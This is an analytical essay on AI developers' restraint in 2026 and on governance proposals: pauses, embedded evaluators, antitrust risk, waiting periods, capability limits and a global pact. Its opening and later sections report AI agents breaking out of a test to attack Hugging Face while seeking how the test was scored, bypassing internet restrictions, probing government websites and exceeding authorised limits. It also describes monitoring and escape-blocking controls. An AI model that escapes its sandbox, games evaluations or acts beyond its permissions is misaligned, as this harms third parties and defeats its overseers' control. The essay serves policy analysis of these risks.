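By then OpenAI had a more immediate reason to slow down. Between 11 and 13 July, a group of its AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It seems they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

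On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

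Anthropic had similar trouble, and in July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pauses, so rivals couldn't have matched them while they lasted.

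Both companies also changed how they supervise their models. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, and cut most of its computing clusters' outgoing internet traffic. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. These measures probably cost more than the pauses, because the companies have to keep paying for them.

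### Amodei's September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents could do if it misbehaved as badly. He wanted every developer to act as if the attack had happened to it.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that parts of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

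Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match the pledge on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. None of them announced a limit on development speed. Three days later, Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He may have seen no use for an agreement because Meta had delayed the model without one.

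The evaluators' access has been more limited than the pledge implied. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's essay. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says neither has provided the full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Even so, the access pledge is the only promise of the half-year that a rival publicly matched and that outsiders can partly check.

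Amodei's company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his essay. The release shows how little the replies had committed anyone to. It didn't break any promise, since he had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A model released in September also reflects decisions made months earlier.

### OpenAI's second pause and the White House accord

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent bypassed internet restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would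 resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it made that judgement itself.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This may be the most expensive act of restraint of the half-year, since OpenAI held back a finished product while its rivals were selling theirs, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released six days earlier.

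The next day President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The Associated Press reported that Trump said the companies would "self-police". That is accurate, because each company's auditor examines that company and nobody gains the power to stop a rival. Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown two weeks earlier, so the accord is probably the most his administration was then willing to ask for.

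### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. He said the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would use it to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready in January. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over a hundred more.

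After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

Safety incidents caused the earlier pauses, but La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei saying that none caused this delay. The delay is also harder to verify. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. But Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October in the filing for its stock market listing, where it warned investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have led to lawsuits under securities law,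 which gives some assurance that the delay was real, though not that it was as long as Anthropic says.

Anthropic's shares rose about 5% on the day of the essay, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, which cites CNBC. The rise may be only weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay, since index funds had to buy the shares that day. Three weeks earlier Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so it still had new products to sell.

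OpenAI published a statement the same day saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement gave no threshold or timetable. No rival appears to have matched the six weeks.

### A law against suppressing competition

American companies that agree to compete less may be breaking antitrust law, whereas no outside law stops honeybee workers from suppressing competition by eating one another's eggs.

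On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, on behalf of other subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The complaint treats the essay and the same-day replies as most of the alleged agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the complaint traces the agreement's start to the July letter.

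The case is at an early stage, and the court doesn't appear to have decided yet whether there was an agreement or whether it was illegal. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its part of the case to arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that rivals agreed, and that their agreement restrained trade unreasonably. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct doesn't by itself prove an agreement. But an agreement needn't be secret or written down. If an agreement simply limits what the companies produce, courts usually condemn it without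 considering its benefits. In other cases they weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

Safety is a poor defence for an agreement to compete less. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. The complaint against the AI companies relies on the same principle. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes its claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

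The principle exists for a good reason. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would reduce pollution. They settled and promised not to do so. AI developers say they would slow down for the public's benefit, but if a judge accepted that argument, companies that wanted to slow down at the public's expense, as the carmakers had, would soon make it too.

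The suit's weakness is that the four companies set no joint limit and kept releasing models. To win, the plaintiffs need to show that the companies agreed on something specific and that subscribers lost by it. These facts would help the companies in court, but they also make their restraint look limited. If the companies did agree on a limit, they would be at much greater legal risk, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

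*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a safety test. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause together, use one auditor whose findings would bind them all, or be required to pause by law. Antitrust law is mostly a problem for the second and third, and there are several ways to reduce that risk.

- **Acting alone.** A company may slow its own work for any reason. Anthropic's delay took this form.
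- **Asking the government together.** Courts protect joint requests for legislation, even when rivals want a law that restricts competition. The employees' letter was such a request. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.
- **Cooperating on research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages that companies face over joint projects they register with the government. This would suit shared safety research, but the act generally excludes agreements restricting what members research separately.
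- **Asking the Justice Department first.** Companies can describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer doesn't stop subscribers or state governments from suing.
- **Using the Defense Production Act.** Federal officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement among rivals for national defence, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies.
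- **Passing a statute.** In 1969 American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted their agreement from antitrust law. Congress banned the adverts instead, so the companies no longer needed an agreement.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that developers needn't wait for one "to begin the work of providing this confidence", probably meaning work on matters such as evaluators. An antitrust exemption looked unlikely. At a Senate hearing, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give one to the most powerful companies in history. American permission wouldn't protect developers in Europe, where the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better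 than the law required.

Conditional commitments are the tool best suited to a repeated race, but they are also among the riskiest legally. They work best when each developer announces what it will do if its rivals do the same, and the rivals visibly respond. That exchange can look very much like an offer and its acceptance. A developer that slows down alone is safe from antitrust law, but it gives its rivals no reason to follow.

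### Policing, cooperation or self-protection

The record fits three explanations to different degrees. Developers may have policed one another, they may have cooperated as long as others did, or each may have acted to protect itself after its own accidents.

There is almost no sign of AI developers policing one another, and none is known to have penalised a rival for moving too fast. The closest example is a habit Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This may well work, but the pressure comes from job candidates, and Anthropic gives up nothing to apply it. Evaluators could become part of a policing system if a bad report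 had consequences, as INPO's grades do for nuclear operators. For now, the company they report on controls much of what they can see and publish.

There is better evidence for conditional cooperation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause AI development. OpenAI matched the evaluator pledge within a day. Anthropic will also wait 14 days if it has to do so alone, but is willing to wait at least four times as long if every frontier developer must. A company that wanted to restrain itself without falling behind would have reason to make that distinction, while one that cared only about its own accidents would not.

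But the evidence of cooperation consists more of promises and proposals than of conduct. When OpenAI paused in September and gave up a release, Anthropic could have responded in kind, but it released two more models in November. Nor did OpenAI match Anthropic's six-week pause. The companies might have responded to each other out of public view, because outsiders know little about training schedules. If so, rivals probably couldn't see those responses either, and unseen responses couldn't have encouraged anyone to continue showing restraint.

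Self-protection explains more of this restraint than anything else. OpenAI's two pauses followed its own agents' escapes, whichever escape prompted the second. Anthropic paused the kinds of testing and training that had gone wrong, and resumed most of them within weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own tests, and a model that exceeds its instructions could expose its seller to lawsuits. Google and SpaceXAI, whose leaders had agreed with Amodei, don't appear to have announced pauses. Hugging Face's disclosure may still have influenced other companies. Anthropic reported its three incidents two weeks later, and may have looked for them because of what had happened at OpenAI. If so, it learned from a rival's accident, which is useful but doesn't require cooperation.

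Anthropic's November delay doesn't fit as easily, since no accident prompted it and Anthropic didn't make it conditional on its rivals. Still, it needn't have been a sacrifice, because protecting a model's weights from thieves protects Anthropic's most valuable property. The two-developer race also suggests that some restraint can benefit the leader. When both developers race, a leader with an 80% chance of winning has an expected payoff of 0.68. If it turns careful, the risk of disaster falls from 15% to 10%, and its expected payoff is still 0.68 if its chance of winning falls to about 75.6%. If its extra care cut the risk by only one point, it would be worse off once its chance of winning fell below about 79.1%. A leading company can therefore have a selfish reason to delay briefly, but not to delay long enough to lose its lead. This fits a six-week delay by a company that had just released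 new models.

The antitrust suit makes the last two explanations harder to tell apart. Since 18 September, any developer that slowed down because its rivals had would have had a strong legal reason not to say so. Even if Anthropic delayed partly in response to OpenAI's September pause, or to prompt its rivals to delay too, its public account would probably read the same. The timing of any further delay would be better evidence. If Anthropic extends its delay in January after a rival holds back, or cuts it short after a rival speeds up, that would point to conditional cooperation. If it starts pretraining as soon as the security work is finished, whatever its rivals do, self-protection would be the better explanation.

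## Which governance proposals hold up once the differences are counted?

AI developers' restraint in 2026 was mostly self-protection. In October, Anthropic asked California to let courts block risky models. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law, partly because a single careless company could endanger everybody. OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later, and Britain's prime minister has proposed a global pact. Any of these proposals would have to work on companies that don't reproduce, aren't alike, keep their own gains, plan ahead and can leave a country.

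### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on 30 November

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern the technology, rather than being a fixed probability. He therefore wants to slow development enough to do it safely, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He concedes a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company has more influence on how others behave but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

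Dario Amodei proposes five rules for companies at or near the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the wording, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the rest.

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or to use it internally, and would publish serious incidents.
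- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and national security, and for loss of human control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly an employee's access, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
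- A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- The government could block models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no values.

Amodei intends the wait to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. He says models can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Companies already use AI for smaller parts of the work, such as writing code that filters training data, and he doesn't object to that.

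He also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. This is hard to reconcile with a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. The draft leaked in October and, according to Diario TI, would have overridden state laws. UA.News reports that one of Anthropic's lobbyists then promised to revise it.

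Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is an "evolving" limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, since people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, however well aligned it was. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be monitorability, roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing.

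OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Suppose a model gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. OpenAI has begun publishing its own progress on this measure, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. OpenAI doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what would happen to a company that exceeded them.

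### Eight proposals and five questions

The table shows how these proposals, and several older ones, fare on five questions that follow from the differences between companies and cells. "No" is the better answer in the first three columns and "yes" in the next two.

| Proposal | Needs competing groups that reproduce? | Needs members that are alike? | Needs shared gains? | Survives exit? | Survives planned evasion? | Result |
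|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central human control over the copying of AI systems | No | No | No | No, once anyone can download a model | Partly | **Stands if amended** to cover unreleased models and large data centres |
| Mandatory risk assessment, audits and evaluators inside companies | No | No | No | Yes, in a large market | Partly | **Stands as it is** in the United States; smaller countries should tie it to sales |
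| A 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | No | No | No | Only if tied to sales | Partly | **Stands if amended** to count many small improvements together |
| OpenAI's evolving limit | No | No | Yes, unless somebody enforces it | No | No | **Stands if amended** with a regulator and better measures |
| Court power to block risky models | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | **Stands if amended** to follow sales or apply nationally |
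| A global pact | No | No | Partly | Yes, if outsiders lose trade | Only with inspections | **Stands if amended** with both |
| Voluntary accords | No | No | Yes | No | No | **Loses its support** |
| Pooled profits among companies | No | No | It has to create them | No | No | **Loses its support** |

None of the proposals needs industries to reproduce or companies to be alike, because a government can impose a rule without waiting for selection to spread it. The biological reason for expecting the rules to work does depend on reproduction. Honeybee workers police one another because colonies did better when they did, and no industry has that kind of history. But a rule can still work for another reason, such as making cheating unprofitable. A proposal fails only if its own mechanism doesn't work among companies.

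### Inspections and the power to block a model

The two-developer race shows why inspection could work without any help from biology. Racing against a careful rival returns 0.63 of the prize, and being careful returns 0.475. Suppose inspectors catch a racing developer with probability *d* and block its model, so that it earns nothing. Care is then the better choice if

*(1 − d) × 0.63 < 0.475*

which means that *d* must exceed about 25%. If the rival is racing, the two returns are 0.425 and 0.27, and *d* must exceed about 36%. Inspectors who can block a model therefore don't need to catch every offender. Fines would have to be very large to do the same job. Racing gains a developer 0.155 of the prize, so a fine of a tenth of the prize wouldn't deter it even if inspectors never missed.

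Amodei's rules include the power to block models, and they cover models that a company uses only internally. American developers would find it hard to avoid these rules by moving abroad, since they would still need American chips and cloud services. A smaller country should make its rule a condition of selling there and apply it to every frontier model the company trains. Otherwise a developer could sell an older model that passes the tests and keep the new one for its own use.

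Planned evasion is the bigger problem. Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law, separate from its own scaling policy, and says this shows it will write one document for the law and another "for real". Evaluators inside the company should be harder to fool because they can watch what staff do when nobody is preparing for a test, just as researchers caught Volkswagen by testing its cars on ordinary roads. The law would have to guarantee their access, so that the company doesn't choose what they see, and let them publish their findings.

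How companies pay auditors matters too. In a letter of 15 October to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, Anthropic made the useful suggestion that companies pay into a state-run fund, so that auditors wouldn't depend on the companies they audit. Newsom had set up a working group in September to suggest ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the letter, drawing on Politico's reporting.

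The letter also called for giving courts the power to block models. Independent evaluators would pass their findings to the state's attorney general, who could go to court if a catastrophe seemed likely soon. A judge could then halt a model's release, internal use or further development. Anthropic agreed that developers should be able to shut down their models quickly, but warned that a law that covered only shutdowns could give false comfort. Five days later, OpenAI's recommendations to Newsom supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders.

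A court order blocking a model is a real penalty, but needing a judge's agreement weakens it. If judges blocked only half the models that evaluators reported, then to deter racing, evaluators would have to catch a racing developer about 49% of the time when its rival was careful and about 73% when its rival was racing. Judges might also hesitate, since they would often have to rule on a catastrophe that hadn't happened.

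A slower process has the advantage of being visible to everyone. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) contrast laws with the export controls that the US government used against Anthropic in June and lifted within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite legal scholars who call such measures less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. A developer can also plan better around a known legal test than around a president's shifting preferences, which makes the test easier both to comply with and to evade.

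California can regulate Anthropic and OpenAI because both are based there, but a state power over their internal use of AI would give them a reason to leave. Making compliance a condition of selling to Californians would remove most of that reason, and a federal law would remove nearly all of it.

### A wait before new models help to build the next

A wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work *m* times as fast. In a wait of *W* days they get through what would have taken *W/m* days with the new model, so the delay is

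*W × (1 − 1/m)*

A 90-day wait delays research by 30 days if the new model would make research one and a half times as fast, and by 60 days if it would make research three times as fast. The rule has little effect while AI contributes little to research and a larger one once it contributes a lot, which is what Amodei wants. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used his group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect. If the 60- to 90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks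 respectively. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay.

In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lifland estimates that the wait would provide at most a sixth of that before AI research was fully automated. Häggström (2026), who wants AI development to stop, is harsher about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

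The wait could also make promises of restraint easier to keep. In the repeated race, they get harder to keep as the chance of a decisive lead rises. A company that can't immediately use its best model to build a better one should be less likely to gain that lead, though nobody has measured by how much.

A company could evade the rule by dividing a large improvement into many small ones, none of them "significantly" better than the last. The agency should therefore measure improvement since the last wait, not since the last model. A company could also describe capability research as safety research, which is exempt. Tech Trenches notes that in Anthropic's 14-day experiment, Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research. Under a law, evaluators would need to see what staff use the model for, and records of computing use would help them check this.

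Because the wait governs internal use, the threat of lost sales doesn't automatically back it. A country could add that threat by banning sales of any model built by breaking the rule, even if the violation happened abroad. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up a similar ban because customs officers couldn't have enforced it, but an AI regulator has a better chance because evaluators could read the company's training records.

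### A limit on how capable AI may become

OpenAI's limit currently depends on developers accepting it. OpenAI says shared standards are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and gives the example of its own pause in September, which it made without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards. But a careless company gains most when only its rivals follow the standard. Unless developers shared their gains, each would have a reason to stay out, so the proposal needs a regulator.

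It also needs a better measure than perplexity. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A developer could also stop just short of a perplexity threshold and then use reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's problem-solving without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Nvidia did something similar when it slowed its chips to just below the American export limit. OpenAI says perplexity should be used "alongside other evaluations", which would have to cover the finished model.

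A perplexity figure also doesn't show how a model compares with a person. Somebody would still have to decide which figure is too far above human ability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" whose details matter a lot and left the decision to society.

Amodei's rule about thresholds would provide the missing regulator but doesn't set the thresholds. Diario TI reports that he welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common scale, so the two proposals could be combined. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. This looks harder to get around, since an inspector can count chips more easily than judge whether a safeguard matches a capability. Companies could still mislabel some research, and the cap would need regular tightening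 as better algorithms got more out of the same chips. I expect a regulator would need both kinds of limit.

### Central control over copying

The proposal to centralise control over the copying of AI systems retains more of its biological support than the others do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it still applies, because it concerns AI systems, which are copied, rather than companies. The comparison with a body fails, however. A body's cells mostly restrain themselves because they descend from one egg, and rival developers have no such reason to accept a common authority.

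The warning applies when uncontrolled copies of a model multiply faster than controlled ones. Suppose an authority controls 99% of the copies and their number stays constant, while the other 1% double every month. The uncontrolled copies become the majority in the seventh month. But if they can't copy themselves and people rarely copy them, they stay at about 1%. Copies also need computers to run on, which gives the authority another way to slow their spread.

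Total control is already impossible for models that anyone can download. The proposal makes more sense if it covers the weights of unreleased frontier models, which developers can guard against theft, and the large data centres that could run many copies of a model. Those data centres are in several countries, so one government could control only some of them.

### A global pact, voluntary accords and pooled profits

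Biology gives no reason to expect a global pact of the kind the British prime minister proposed, since a single worldwide group has no rival groups to outcompete. But governments can make one deliberately, as they did with CFCs. A pact would deal with developers moving abroad better than any national law. Few countries make the most advanced chips or have frontier developers, so it could start without every country, but it would need the United States and China.

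Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He welcomed the hotline that the two governments have agreed on for reporting AI incidents. Lifland thinks this falls far short. He thinks the risk becomes very small only after many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

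The repeated race gives Lifland's opening move some support, because two developers who copy each other's last move stay careful only if both start that way. But China would need to be able to verify the pause, and nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is computing. So the pact would need inspectors in data centres and chip factories, and limits on trade in chips with countries that stayed out. Countries with no frontier developer would also want a share of the benefits in return for joining.

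Voluntary accords, such as the one at the White House in September, don't hold up because they have no way to deal with a company that breaks its word. Frank's model allows strangers to police one another, but its members share what the group produces, unlike rival AI companies. The antitrust suit also makes a serious agreement risky for rivals. An accord can still be useful as a first draft of a law, and it may help auditors gain access to companies.

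Ramzanali and Lenhart mention a stronger version that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in the summer, a body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises FINRA. A similar body for AI would resemble the nuclear industry's INPO with the regulator's powers added, and would no longer be a voluntary accord.

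Pooling profits would make racing pointless if every developer joined, but the leader, whose participation matters most, has the least reason to join. A leader that expects to win the two-developer race four times in five has an expected return of 0.68 even if both race, but only 0.475 if it joins an equal pool and both are careful. Companies that joined could hide profits by spending more on computing or by moving them to a subsidiary.

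American antitrust law is another obstacle to pooling profits among companies. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had fixed prices and pooled their profits, and it took an act of Congress the next year to protect such arrangements. So pooling among companies fails, and would need a different mechanism. Benefit sharing between governments, as part of a pact, is a better prospect.

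### Do such rules favour the largest companies?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, says rules like Amodei's serve Anthropic. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. In August 2026 Sacks called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle offices known for their queues, and predicted that China would win while models waited for approval. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes these remarks and adds the economic argument that an expensive regulator keeps new companies out.

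Compliance costs are largely fixed, so the reasoning is sound but incomplete. In a hypothetical example, audits and reports that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, and half at one with $100 million.

However, Amodei's law wouldn't apply to the smaller company. Most start-ups don't train frontier models, and many build on models that others have released. Sacks himself said in July that Cursor and Thinking Machines had both started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and trained it further on their own data (ChinaTechNews, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Neither would pay for audits unless its own model reached the frontier. By then it would probably be spending billions on training, and $50 million would add only 2.5% to a budget of $2 billion. A waiting period would even help companies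 that are behind if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day one does.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, sees the exemption as a reason to object to the rules. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep competitors out. He is partly right, because large companies do influence the rules. Albergotti judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere, but a sincere company can still prefer rules that suit it. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says that the lobbying that shapes regulation is slow and mostly private, whereas the public is debating AI openly and distrusts the industry. The draft bill that leaked in October is better evidence for Sacks's view than Amodei's essay is, because Anthropic hadn't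 meant the public to read the draft.

The reply to Sacks is weakest for downloadable models that come close to the frontier. No court can recall a model from thousands of private computers, so testing has to come before release, and companies that give their models away have less money to pay for it. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a testing threshold fixed at the level of today's best model would probably cover Chinese downloadable models within about a year. A threshold that rose with the frontier would exempt them, but it would let anyone release a dangerous model without testing once the leading models were far enough ahead.

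A fixed threshold seems better, since a newer model doesn't make an older one less dangerous. The public or the largest developers could pay to test smaller developers' models, perhaps through a fund like the one Anthropic suggested, with contributions in proportion to revenue. Sacks's worry about queues would remain if the testers had too few staff. Licensing private testers would help, as would a deadline after which a company could go ahead unless the agency objected.

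### Can rules hold while countries compete?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi raises a doubt that applies to every national rule. He describes an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everybody became a farmer, although nobody had decided that humanity should farm.

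Assadi names three things that could stop such a process. A world government could ban practices that are harmful but give an advantage. Strong multilateral coordination could let states prevent them together. A strong defensive advantage could let each state ignore the pressure, because rivals couldn't overrun it. He finds it hard to see what else would work, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that none of the three comes about. For example, if the chance of a world government is 10%, the chance of strong coordination if there is no world government is 30%, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither is 20%, then the chance that none comes about is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. These figures are invented, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular ones.

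A national AI law provides none of the three. The global pact attempts strong coordination. It would face the two obstacles that Assadi lists for rational states, which are private information and the difficulty of committing to a promise. Inspections address the private information, and trade limits address the difficulty of commitment.

But Assadi is asking whether humanity can escape competitive pressure for good. Even if it can't, a safety rule that held for a few critical years would be worth having. He also accepts that countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He thinks this freedom may not last, because it depends on unusual wealth and on technology changing too fast for selection to catch up. Neither condition is likely to end in the next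 few years.

Competition leaves less room for regulation in AI than in energy, and the American lead gives a rough measure of that room. Risk assessments and evaluators would shorten the lead very little. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the automation of most white-collar work by three and a half to five months, or about 30% to 80% of a lead of six to twelve months. The United States could probably accept that delay on its own, but not the years of slowdown that Lifland wants.

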